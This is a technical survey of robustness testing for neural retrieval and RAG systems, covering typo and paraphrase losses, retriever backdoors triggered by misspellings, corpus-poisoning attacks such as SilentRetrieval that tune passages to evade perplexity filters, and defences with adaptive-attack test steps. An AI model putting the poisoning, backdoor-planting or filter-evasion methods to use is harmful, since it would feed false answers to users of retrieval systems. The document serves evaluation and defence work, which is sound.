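Changes to queries usually come from the users themselves, who mistype words, leave out small ones and phrase the same need in many ways. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, write that misspelled queries make up a significant part of commercial search traffic. Wording varies even more. In UQV100, a dataset of queries that crowd workers wrote after reading short stories about someone's need, each story produced an average of 57.7 different queries. A system that fails on such queries is unreliable, but it hasn't been attacked, so the appropriate measure is the average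 loss in retrieval quality over the changes that people really make.

A tester may instead search for the most damaging version of each query. The more typos the tester tries, the more failures they find, just as an attacker does better by trying many sentences and keeping the best. The result shows how fragile the rankings are, but not how often users' own typos make the system lose the relevant passage.

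An altered query is part of an attack only when someone other than the searcher influences its wording to change the results. An attacker could plant an unusual phrase in a video and invite viewers to search for it, or get the phrase into a site's suggested searches. A language-model agent that reads a web page may also copy wording from that page into its follow-up searches. In each case the attacker knows the query in advance and can prepare a passage for it. GASLITE always succeeded in this setting. The attacker may not need optimized text, since a search for an invented phrase that occurs in only one passage will return that passage under BM25 too.

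A test of an agent should therefore include the step before the search, when the agent writes its query. The tester plants the phrase on a page, lets the agent work on ordinary tasks, and counts how often the phrase appears in its queries and how often the prepared passage appears in the results.

### How one wrong letter moves the query vector

BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and splits any word outside it into smaller pieces. *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) gives the example of "information", which is a single token but becomes four when misspelled as "infromation": "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion".

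An MS MARCO query has about seven tokens on average. If one of them is "information", a typo that splits it into four new tokens lengthens the query to ten and moves every later word three positions along. The encoder then has to derive the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in many unrelated words, instead of from the vector it learned for "information".

Zhuang and Zuccon put one typo into each of 6,975 development queries and repeated this ten times with different random choices. The typo changed at least one token in every query and two or three tokens in 77% of them. When more tokens changed, the misspelled query's vector was less similar to the original's, and the search results were worse.

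The number of changed tokens is only a rough guide to the damage. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, point out that "robustness" splits into the tokens "robust" and "ness", and that "robustnessd" keeps both and only adds a "d". A typo that turns "apple" into "apply" also changes just one token, but it produces a different word.

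In BM25, a misspelled query word matches only passages that contain the same misspelling, so it usually adds nothing to a passage's score. The other query words count as before.

### Running the test

MS MARCO contains few misspelled queries, so the tester has to create them.

1. Choose the queries. The development set works for typos. For rewordings, the judged TREC queries are better, because the development labels come from passages that Bing retrieved for the original wording. A rewording may bring up an equally good passage that has no label.
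2. Generate typos. Insert, delete or replace a letter, swap two neighboring letters, or substitute a letter from an adjacent key. Change one word per query, leave out stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"), and make about ten versions of each query.
3. Generate the other changes separately. Swap two words, replace a word with a synonym, remove the stopwords, or paraphrase the whole query, for example by translating it into another language and back.
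4. Have people compare each altered query with the original, without seeing the search results. Discard exact copies and queries whose meaning has changed. Typos and reorderings need this check too, since one letter turns "search typo" into "search type", and swapping the cities in "flights from London to Paris" reverses the journey.
5. Run the whole system on the altered queries. Then give the retriever the original query and only the reranker the altered one, which shows how much of the loss comes from the reranker.
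6. Compare the results query by query, using MRR@10 for the development set or nDCG@10 for the TREC queries.

The relative loss is

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{\sum_q\bigl(M(q)-\bar M(q')\bigr)}{\sum_q M(q)}$$

where $M(q)$ is the score for the original query and $\bar M(q')$ is the average over its altered versions. Summing before dividing avoids a division by zero for queries that already failed without a typo. As with several targets per query, the confidence interval should use the number of original queries.

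### What typos cost the older models

In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking* (2021), Zhuang and Zuccon applied the five typo types to the MS MARCO development queries, changing one word of more than three letters in each. They also trained versions of the models on misspelled queries. The BERT model reranked the dense retriever's candidates.

| System | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, typos | Loss |
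|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 36% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 52% |
| Dense retriever trained on typos | 0.300 | 0.219 | 27% |
| BERT reranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 34% |
| BERT reranker trained on typos | 0.374 | 0.289 | 23% |

(The paper's text gives 24.3% for the retriever trained on typos, but 27.0% follows from the scores in its table.)

The dense retriever lost a larger share of its score than BM25 did but still scored slightly higher, so a tester should report the score with typos as well as the loss. The ordinary retriever's recall in the top 1,000 also fell from 0.940 to 0.712. The reranker could not rank the passages that the retriever missed, so part of the reranker's loss came from the retriever. For about 300 queries, the typos improved the dense retriever's ranking, generally because they fell on unimportant words.

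The loss depends heavily on which word gets the typo. When Zhuang and Zuccon left stopwords alone in their 2022 paper, BM25's score fell by 49% to 0.095, instead of to 0.120. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested this more directly by altering each eligible word with a probability of 0.2 under three different rules for eligibility. Their dense retriever's score fell from 0.281 on clean queries to 0.151 when any word could change and 0.118 when only non-stopwords could. It was 0.105 when typos appeared only in phrases that the query shared with its labelled passage, which are often names. Recall in the top 1,000 was then 0.597, so a reranker could not have recovered about four in ten of the labelled passages.

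Typos also hurt retrieval more when the misspelled word was rarer in the training queries. A test that puts typos in random words may therefore understate the problem for a search engine whose users mostly look for product names or medical terms.

Synthetic typos may also differ from real ones, but they seem to be a reasonable substitute when testing a model with no defence. For their 2022 paper, Zhuang and Zuccon built DL-Typo, a set of 60 misspelled queries from AOL's search logs, each paired with a corrected version. They judged an average of 64 MS MARCO passages per query. An ordinary dense retriever scored an nDCG@10 of 0.722 on the corrected queries and 0.283 on the misspelled ones, a loss of 61%. Synthetic typos reduced the same model's MRR@10 by a similar amount, 58%.

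### Rewordings that change the question

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) studied a wider range of changes. They compared pairs of UQV100 queries written for the same need and found that 57% of the differences left the meaning unchanged. They then wrote ten programs to imitate such changes, as well as misspellings, which UQV100's makers had corrected. They tested seven ranking models, including BM25 and a BERT reranker, on the 43 judged TREC queries from 2019.

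Misspellings lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25, paraphrases by 0.08 and a switch to keyword style by 0.05. Swapping two words lowered it by less than 0.01, partly because BM25 ignores word order. Scores on individual queries could fall much more. Changing "define visceral" to "what is visceral" cut a BERT reranker's score by 38%, and misspelling "theraderm" in "what is theraderm used for" reduced it to zero.

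When Penha and colleagues gave the altered query to the whole system, the average loss was about 20%. It was 9% when the retriever received the original query and only the reranker received the altered one, so both stages contribute. They also ruled out the possibility that nDCG fell because altered queries brought up more unjudged passages, which would lower the score even if they were good. The top ten contained slightly more judged passages than with the original queries.

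Good paraphrases were hard to generate automatically. The researchers read the outputs and kept those that preserved the meaning and made the intended kind of change. They kept only 37% of the synonym replacements based on WordNet, a dictionary database, compared with 63% of those chosen by word vectors. They kept 53% of the back-translations through German and 60% of the outputs from a paraphrase model. Some rejected outputs were harmless copies of the original, but others changed the question, such as "what is blackness energy" for "what is dark energy".

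The paper's detailed results may still include some of the rejected queries. Its main table is supposed to use the original query wherever a paraphrase failed the check, which should make the average loss smaller than for valid paraphrases alone. But the table's scores imply an average loss of 0.10 for paraphrases, more than the 0.08 reported in the text. Anyone who reuses these figures should recompute them from the individual queries.

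### Retrievers built on large language models

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues also tested eight dense retrievers on altered queries. On the MS MARCO development set, misspellings reduced nDCG@10 by about 42% for Contriever (the version trained on MS MARCO) and 17% for BGE-M3, the two older-style encoders. The loss was 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose retrievers built on language models, and about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, two of the reasoning-trained retrievers.

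Using a large language model therefore helps some retrievers handle typos, but not all. The percentage losses also don't show differences in the clean scores. DIVER starts at 0.314 and Contriever at 0.407, but both score about 0.23 after typos. Qwen3 starts at 0.437 and stays above 0.38 even with the largest loss in the range.

Model size may contribute to robustness against misspellings. On Natural Questions, misspellings lowered the score of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 17.4% and that of the 8-billion-parameter model by 10.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training on large amounts of noisy web text makes models more tolerant of typos, but they didn't test this explanation.

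On MS MARCO, synonyms caused losses of 22% to 27% for every model, and paraphrases caused losses of 13% to 20%. Li and colleagues conclude that synonyms are difficult for all kinds of retrievers. That conclusion is doubtful because their set-up includes no check that the altered queries kept their meaning. They used the same synonym and paraphrase methods as Penha and colleagues and chose at random between the two synonym methods. At the rates Penha and colleagues measured, this would give valid synonym queries only about half the time.

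If a replacement changes the question, a good retriever should return different passages, and its score against the old labels should fall. This could also explain why such different models lost similar amounts. The study's own examples suggest that some replacements may have changed the question. One synonym replacement turns "come out" into "arriving out", and one paraphrase turns King, a character in the video game Tekken, into "the King of Tekken". Repeating the test on only the valid queries would show how much of the loss is due to the retrievers.

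Removing stopwords reduced retrieval performance by 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, where many queries already resemble lists of keywords. Word order mattered most on Natural Questions, where Contriever's performance fell by 3% and that of several retrievers built on language models fell by more. Most of these models process text from left to right, so a swap changes the context of every word after it. GTE processes text in both directions and was more stable. But when Li and colleagues converted the smallest Qwen3 model to work in both directions and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, it did not become consistently more stable. They note that such a conversion may need much more training to have an effect.

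### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to train on typos. In the method that Zhuang and Zuccon introduced in 2021, each training query has a 50% chance of getting a random typo. The labelled passage stays the same, so the model learns to find it with or without the typo.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a training loss that pulls the vector of a misspelled query toward the original's and away from those of other queries. On queries with typos in random words, training with misspelled queries raised their retriever's MRR@10 from 0.151 to 0.220, and adding the new loss raised it to 0.228. The score on queries without typos did not fall. To check whether the trained model had merely learned to ignore misspelled words, they deleted those words and ran the original retriever. This worked almost as well as the trained model when the misspelled word was unimportant but much worse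 when it was important, so the trained model must recover some of the word's meaning.

*Self-teaching*, from Zhuang and Zuccon's 2022 paper, uses the model's own scores for the correctly spelled query as the target for the misspelled one. Softmax turns the scores of a set of passages into shares $s(p)$ for the clean query and $s'(p)$ for the misspelled one. The training loss is

$$L=L_{CE}+\sum_p s'(p)\log\frac{s'(p)}{s(p)}$$

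where $L_{CE}$ is the usual loss on the clean query, and training treats $s$ as fixed in the second term. Suppose there are two passages, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for the clean query and 0.6 and 0.4 for the misspelled one. The second term is 0.31. If training moves the misspelled query's shares to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.04.

A third approach replaces the tokenizer. CharacterBERT builds one vector for each word from its letters, so the vector for the misspelling "infromation" can stay close to the one for "information".

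Spelling correction fixes the query before retrieval and leaves the retriever unchanged. Zhuang and Zuccon tested pyspellchecker, a free rule-based program, and Microsoft's Bing spell checker, which was trained on large amounts of search data. The table gives MRR@10 for the development queries and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo.

| System | Development, clean | Development, typos | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, misspelled |
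|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT retriever | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| BERT, trained on typos | 0.325 | 0.215 | 0.737 | 0.408 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 | 0.716 | 0.297 |
| CharacterBERT, trained on typos | 0.331 | 0.251 | 0.713 | 0.443 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |
| pyspellchecker, then BERT | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
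| Bing spell checker, then BERT | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |

CharacterBERT helps little without special training. With self-teaching, it loses 19% of its score on synthetic typos but 33% on the real ones in DL-Typo. The ordinary BERT retriever loses almost the same amount on both sets, so real typos are not much harder in themselves. A likely reason for CharacterBERT's gap is that it was trained on the same five typo types that the synthetic test uses. Testers should therefore evaluate typo-trained models on real misspellings, or at least on a type of error left out of training.

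The Bing spell checker almost eliminates the loss on DL-Typo. It may do less well on a company's internal names, which are not in its data. Spell checkers can also change words that were already right. pyspellchecker does this, and it lowers the score on clean development queries by 15%.

Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how many queries contain typos. If it lowers the score by $c$ points on each clean query and raises it by $g$ on each misspelled one, it improves the average score when the share of misspelled queries exceeds $c/(c+g)$. For CharacterBERT with self-teaching on DL-Typo, $c$ is 0.016 and $g$ is 0.190, which gives 8%, the same figure that Zhuang and Zuccon report. For pyspellchecker on the development queries, $c$ is 0.049 and $g$ is 0.095, so more than a third of queries would have to contain typos for it to help overall.

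CharacterBERT added only a millisecond to each query, but an operator who switches to it has to encode the whole collection again, because it performed significantly worse when it encoded the queries and ordinary BERT encoded the passages. Typo training also requires encoding the collection again when queries and passages share one encoder. A spell checker needs no new index, but it is another component to maintain. Zhuang and Zuccon did not test a spell checker in front of a typo-trained retriever, though the retriever might handle some of the errors that the checker misses.

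Later work has mostly refined the training. Zhuang and colleagues introduce typos during pre-training, before the model learns to search. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) compares its training method with earlier ones on both BERT and CharacterBERT. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains on several misspelled versions of a query at once.

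### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoored retriever misbehaves only when the query contains a *trigger*, such as the grammatical mistake in the attack mentioned earlier. The attacker doesn't have to influence the query, because enough users will make such mistakes on their own.

The attacker plants the backdoor in the training data. Training pulls each query's vector toward the vector of the passage marked as its answer. An attacker who can add examples could pair queries that contain the trigger with passages that share some feature, such as the same kind of mistake. The model learns to link the two, while the ordinary examples keep its results good on queries without the trigger. The attacker then posts passages with that feature.

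Unlike corpus poisoning, which can affect correctly written queries, a backdoor takes effect only when its trigger is present, so testing on clean queries won't reveal it. Testing on queries with typos may show a drop in performance, but a system with no backdoor that handles typos poorly would show the same drop.

The tester can distinguish a backdoor from ordinary sensitivity to typos by checking which passages replace the good ones. For each altered query, the tester records the passages that enter the top ten only after the change, then counts how many unrelated queries each passage appears for. Ordinary typos should bring up different wrong passages for different queries, while a backdoor should bring up the same small group repeatedly. Some passages appear often in any retriever's results, so the tester also needs the counts from a model trained on trusted data for comparison.

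This check can only find triggers that the tester tries. Adding each of BERT's 30,000 or so tokens to 100 queries takes three million short searches, which is feasible, but there are 900 million possible two-token triggers. If the trigger is a spelling or grammar mistake, further training on trusted data with self-teaching might weaken the backdoor, because self-teaching pushes the altered query's scores back toward those of the clean query. The operator would have to repeat the test to see whether this worked.

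## Checking whether an attack is noticeable and whether a defence holds

An attack that moves a passage into the top ten achieves little if a filter or a reader soon removes the passage, so a tester should measure how easily people and programs notice the attack. Testing a defence is harder because attackers who learn how it works can change their passages to get past it.

### Five measures of stealth

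*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a passage $d$, one token $w_i$ at a time:

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{i}\log P(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that a language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used the small language model GPT-2 and found an average perplexity of 30.2 for ordinary MS MARCO passages and 912.4 for passages made with the gradient search of Zhong and colleagues.

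Because perplexity is an average, a short run of nonsense may barely raise the score of an otherwise ordinary passage. Suppose 56 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 30, and an attacker adds five tokens to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 2,000 each. The perplexity of the whole passage rises only to 42, but a ten-token window containing all five has a perplexity of 245, so a tester should also report the highest window perplexity. Perplexity also fails to flag false statements that are fluently written, and it can be high for legitimate tables, part numbers and chemical names.

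An *acceptability score* comes from a classifier trained on sentences people marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. It can catch a trigger made of broken words even when the rest of the passage reads well, but it misses a grammatical sentence that is false or off topic.

*Semantic similarity* is usually the cosine between the vectors of the original and edited passages. It shows whether a rewrite has drifted from the original subject, but adding "not" can reverse a claim while barely changing the vector. The tester should use a different encoder from the victim model's, since the attack may have manipulated the victim model's vectors. This measure doesn't apply to injected passages, which have no original.

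*Edit distance* counts changed tokens. It is useful for limiting how much an attacker changes, but it is a poor measure of how noticeable the changes are, because a reader may notice one misspelled drug name sooner than a fluent extra sentence. The count also depends on the method used. Hamming distance compares two texts position by position, so inserting a single word at the front can count as a change to almost every position.

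*Human ratings* are the most direct measure of whether an attack is noticeable. Qian had ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rate 600 documents, 150 of each kind, and counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness was at least 4 out of 5. The flag rate was 83.3% for passages made by gradient search, 14.7% for SilentRetrieval's fluent passages and 7.3% for ordinary ones. The last two rates correspond to 22 and 11 documents (p ≈ 0.064), so the study doesn't establish a difference between them, but it doesn't show that the fluent passages pass as ordinary text either.

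Three quarters of those documents came from an attack, whereas a wiki patroller sees mostly honest edits and may be less alert. In a smaller study, three people with Wikipedia editing experience judged that 78% of 50 SilentRetrieval passages would survive a first review, but they saw no ordinary passages, so the figure has no baseline.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose an attacker adds 50 passages to MS MARCO, and the operator runs a perplexity filter that flags 1% of clean passages. MS MARCO has 8,841,823 clean passages, so the filter produces about 88,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 50 poisoned passages, only about one in 1,770 flagged passages is poisoned. A person who spends 30 seconds on each flagged passage would need 737 hours to check them all.

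The operator could delete everything the filter flags, but this would wrongly remove tables, formulas and product codes, which people also search for. If the false alarms were instead a random sample of passages, about 70 of the 6,980 development queries would lose their labelled passage, and the average score would hardly change.

For half the flagged passages to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 177,000. A small clean sample isn't enough to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms on 1,000 clean passages, the 95% interval extends to 0.4%, which would mean 34,000 false alarms on the full collection. The tester should run the filter on all of MS MARCO and count the false alarms.

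The same filter is much more useful on a smaller set of passages. If users add 1,000 passages a day and the operator checks only those, a 1% rate means ten false alarms a day. The operator can also check only retrieved passages. Suppose 1,000 queries return ten passages each, and 20 of the 10,000 are poisoned. The filter then raises about 100 false alarms, and one in six flagged passages is poisoned.

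### Filters at indexing time

Besides measuring perplexity, an operator can check new passages with an embedding-outlier test or a trained detector. One outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average clean vector, relative to how much clean vectors vary in that direction. A trained detector learns from examples of attacked and ordinary passages. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 benchmark by Xuanang Chen and co-authors evaluated detectors that need no examples (spam scores, perplexity and acceptability) and classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa.

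SilentRetrieval is an attack on RAG systems that tries to avoid such filters. The attacker has the retriever's weights and writes one passage for each known query. The attack starts from the passage that the retriever already ranks first, adjusts it to about 100 tokens, and changes up to three tokens at a time to increase

$$\text{sim}\bigl(E(q),E(d)\bigr)-0.1\cdot\max\bigl(0,\;\text{PPL}(d)-50\bigr)$$

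The attack rejects any version of its passage with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage, and the result must stay under the same limit. On the full MS MARCO collection, with Contriever as the retriever, the attack put its passage in the top ten for 81.3% of queries. The average perplexity was 33.1, close to that of ordinary passages.

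When Qian added the false sentence to the unaltered starting passage, the passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 84.6% for the full attack. This control is worth rerunning, because the fall is surprisingly steep for a passage that ranked first before the addition, and the case for the token changes depends on this result.

Qian ran four filters on the passages from four attacks. The table gives the share that each filter detected.

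| Filter | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Trained detector | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

(PoisonedRAG writes passages that support a chosen false answer. The version of GASLITE in this comparison also limits perplexity.)

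The perplexity limit is just above the 95th percentile of clean Natural Questions passages, so the filter flags nearly 5% of them. It therefore flags SilentRetrieval's passages only about twice as often as clean ones. If the attacker has to keep perplexity below 30, the hit rate on Natural Questions falls to 76.3%. But clean passages average 28.4, so a limit of 30 would also reject a large share of them.

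The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the other three filters, so their higher detection rates on fluent passages may partly come from flagging more passages of every kind. The trained detector, a simplified copy of a published one, learned from the passages of Zhong and colleagues but detected fewer of those than the perplexity limit did. To find out whether a detector recognizes new attacks, a tester should leave one family of attacks out of its training data and measure detection on that family.

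### Adversarial training

Developers can also change the model itself. In adversarial training, they add attacked passages to the training data with their original relevance labels, so the model learns to ignore the edits. Perturbation-invariant adversarial training also penalizes the model when its output for an edited passage differs from its output for the original.

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial training on a BERT reranker, mainly for comparison with their own defence, RobustMask. One uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts the token vectors directly without choosing real words. The other trains on examples from the PAT trigger attack. The table shows the attacks' success rates at the top-10 cutoff on the 2019 TREC queries. A semantic collision is an unrelated text that the attacker optimizes until the model scores it as relevant.

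| Reranker | Copied query | Semantic collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD training | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT examples | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

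(The paper's caption calls these figures "defense success", but its text treats them as attack success, the only reading that makes sense for an undefended model.)

Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/41 or 1/42 after rounding, so each probably comes from about 42 queries. Adversarial training can protect against one attack while doing little against another or making it more successful. Training on PAT examples cut PRADA's successes from 33 to 13 but stopped only one more PAT attack. PGD training increased the successes of semantic collisions from 21 to 31, and it lowered nDCG@10 without an attack from 0.710 to 0.668.

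### RobustMask step by step

RobustMask hides random words of each passage from the reranker, in the hope that an attacker's few changed words will often be among them. Liu and colleagues first fine-tune a BERT reranker on masked text, so that the gaps do less harm. To score a passage of $T$ words, the system keeps $k$ words at random positions and replaces the rest with BERT's mask token. It repeats this $n$ times with fresh positions and averages the scores:

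$$g(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\bigl(q,\,M(x,H_i)\bigr)$$

$H_i$ is the set of positions that copy $i$ keeps, and $M$ is the masking operation. The paper also describes a version in which each masked copy votes for one of two passages and the majority wins, but the certificate uses the average scores.

The certificate guarantees that no passage from below rank $K$ can enter the top $K$ if the attacker replaces at most $R$ of its words, whatever the replacements are. An earlier certified defence, CertDR, covers only synonyms from a list that the defender has to know.

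The argument depends on the share of masked copies that keep at least one replaced word:

$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

All other copies are identical before and after the attack, so their scores can't change. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the copies that contain a replaced word. The passage at rank $K$ is safe if its lead over the next passage is larger than $\beta\Delta$.

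For a 56-word passage, $\Delta$ takes these values:

| Words replaced | 30% masked | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 39% | 11% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% | 29% |
| 17 (30% of the passage) | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Suppose the passages at ranks 10 and 11 have average scores of 0.80 and 0.55 with 90% masking. In the worst case ($\beta=1$), one replaced word can add at most 0.11, so the lead of 0.25 is enough for a certificate. Three replaced words could add 0.29, so the lead is too small. A certificate for 17 words would need a lead of 0.90, which neighboring passages will rarely have.

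The paper's bound is much smaller because it multiplies $\beta\Delta$ by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability of one particular mask. This factor is a mistake, as a two-word passage shows. Each masked copy keeps one word, and both copies of the original score 0. The attacker replaces one word, and the copy that keeps the new word scores 1. The average therefore rises by 1/2, but the paper's bound allows at most 1/4.

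With six visible words out of 56, the extra factor is about 1 in 32 million, so the printed rule would certify almost any ranking against almost any edit. Liu and colleagues report much lower shares. They certify the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, and over 20% of top-10 candidates against edits of up to 30% of the words. Their code therefore probably uses a different rule, and a tester should check the code before relying on these figures.

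The estimate of $\beta$ is also a problem, because the paper's algorithm computes it from masked copies of the original passage, while an attacker chooses words that score higher than the original ones. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is safe but certifies fewer rankings. The averages are also estimated from a limited number of copies, so a strict certificate needs a margin for sampling error.

The certificate covers only replaced words. An inserted word moves every later word by one position, so the masked copies differ almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues tested inserted triggers by cutting the same number of words from the end of the passage, which keeps the length constant but still shifts the text. The evidence for the defence against copied queries, collisions and PAT is therefore only experimental. The certificate can't cover injected passages either.

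In those experiments, RobustMask did better than adversarial training against most attacks when it masked 60% or more. The introduction reports that it cut PRADA's success from 57.4% to 16.7%, but neither figure appears in the results tables. The protection is weaker further down the list. With 90% masking, copied queries succeeded 11.9% of the time at the top-10 cutoff and 38.1% at the top-20 cutoff.

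Masking 60% of the words lowered MRR@10 on the development queries only slightly, from 0.343 to 0.341, although an ordinary BERT reranker in the same table scored 0.352. The table has no clean score for 90% masking, which gave the best protection but leaves only six words visible in a 56-word passage. On the dense retriever BGE-M3, 90% masking reduced the success rate of all four attacks to 0%. Without a clean score for that version, a reader can't tell whether the model is robust or has stopped responding to the text. The test also used so few queries that the true success rate could be as high as about 8%.

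The defence also multiplies the number of model runs needed for ranking. The paper's experiments use 50, 100 and 200 masked copies per candidate. With 100 copies, ranking 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 runs instead of 1,000.

### Other defences at ranking time

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test how stable a dense retriever's score is. They disturb each pair of query and passage 20 times, for example by masking random tokens or switching off random parts of the network. Each time, they compute the gradient $g_r$ of the score with respect to a small, fixed set of the model's weights. An optimized passage may owe its score to a few fragile features, in which case the gradient should change a lot when the disturbance removes them. The method measures the agreement between the $R$ gradients as

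$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\bigl\lVert\frac1R\sum_r g_r\bigr\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

and subtracts a penalty based on $-\log\text{Rep}$ from the passage's score. Two identical gradients give a Rep of 1 and no penalty. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.71 and a penalty of 0.35. A further penalty, capped at 6, applies when some of the runs deviate strongly from the average.

These penalties are large relative to the scores, which are cosines between −1 and 1, so stability can easily outweigh relevance. A gate is meant to spare low-scoring passages by multiplying the penalties by $\sigma(s-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a high score for that query. But for scores within 0.2 of $\mu$, the gate stays between 0.45 and 0.55, so it roughly halves the penalties for all of those passages.

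On MS MARCO, ProGRank reduced the share of answers that a language-model judge labelled as successful attacks from 89.1% to 0%. Without an attack, it lowered answer quality from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but raised it from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions (each dataset has its own measure). A query took almost five seconds on average, with only 50 clean candidates plus the poisoned ones. With 1,000 candidates, the same settings would need 20,000 gradient computations per query unless the operator probed only the top few.

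Combining the dense retriever with BM25, which completely resisted gradient-optimized passages in the 2023 tests, needs less computation. One common method scores each passage by adding $1/(60+\text{rank})$ for each list it appears in. A nonsense passage that is first in the dense list but missing from BM25's scores 0.0164, which puts it below a passage at rank 50 in both lists, which scores 0.0182.

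Fluent passages that contain query words lose much less. In Qian's tests on Natural Questions, adding BM25 reduced SilentRetrieval's top-10 rate from 84.6% to 79.2%. Adding a MiniLM cross-encoder instead reduced it to 73.2%, and adding both reduced it to 67.3%.

### Looking for coordinated passages after retrieval

When an attacker plants several passages with the same false answer, the passages resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to protect RAG systems. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distances between their vectors. It then scores every group of at least three passages by relevance to the query, size and compactness, and deletes the group with the highest score.

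Against five PoisonedRAG passages per query on MS MARCO, GuardRAG removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the clean ones. The attack's success rate with this defence was 8%, averaged over six language models. Without the defence, the rate was 23% for GPT-4o and 87% for Llama-2-13B, two of the six models.

If an attacker plants only one or two passages, they fall below the minimum group size, so GuardRAG may delete three clean passages that agree and leave the poisoned ones in place. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens when few poisoned passages are retrieved. When they tested clean results that contained several paraphrases of the correct evidence, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the clean passages, and answer accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary clean results.

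TRACE can also mistake agreement among clean passages for an attack. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this detector, which uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the language model's answer. It raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across several passages. The paper reports detection rates above 90% in nearly all its tests and false-alarm rates that tuning can bring below 10%, but these results come from different settings. With one balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean queries. When at least three clean passages supported the right answer, it raised a false alarm in 39.2% of evaluations (20 of 51).

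### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In a static test, the tester creates the attack against the undefended system and replays it with the defence switched on. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimizes against it. An adaptive test could go as follows:

1. Run the attack without the defence, to confirm that the search works.
2. Add the defence to the attacker's objective. Against a reranker, Qian maximized a weighted sum of the retriever's and the reranker's scores, minus the perplexity penalty.
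3. If the defence is random, optimize the average over many random draws. Against RobustMask, the attacker would raise the average score of the masked copies. Repetition might be enough: with 90% masking, a word that occurs once in 56 words is visible in 11% of copies, but a word that occurs ten times is visible in 71%.
4. Allow more computing time. Qian's attack took 42 minutes per passage against the reranker instead of 15.
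5. Remove the limit on edits as a check. An attacker who can replace the whole passage can copy the top result, so success should approach 100%. If it doesn't, the search is probably faulty.

The table shows which of the defences in this section have faced such an attacker in the papers that report them.

| Defence | Adaptive test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Yes, by SilentRetrieval | Detects 8.7% |
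| MiniLM reranker | Yes | Top-10 rate rises from 73.2% to 79.4% |
| BM25 and MiniLM reranker | Yes | Top-10 rate rises from 67.3% to 71.6% |
| ProGRank | Yes | Judged success on MS MARCO rises from 0% to 1.9% |
| GuardRAG | Yes, on HotpotQA | Success of 6% or 23%, depending on the attack |
| GPT-4 judge, trained detector, Mahalanobis distance | No, only fluent passages | Detect 14% to 34% |
| PGD and PAT training | No | Static results only |
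| RobustMask | No | Static results only |

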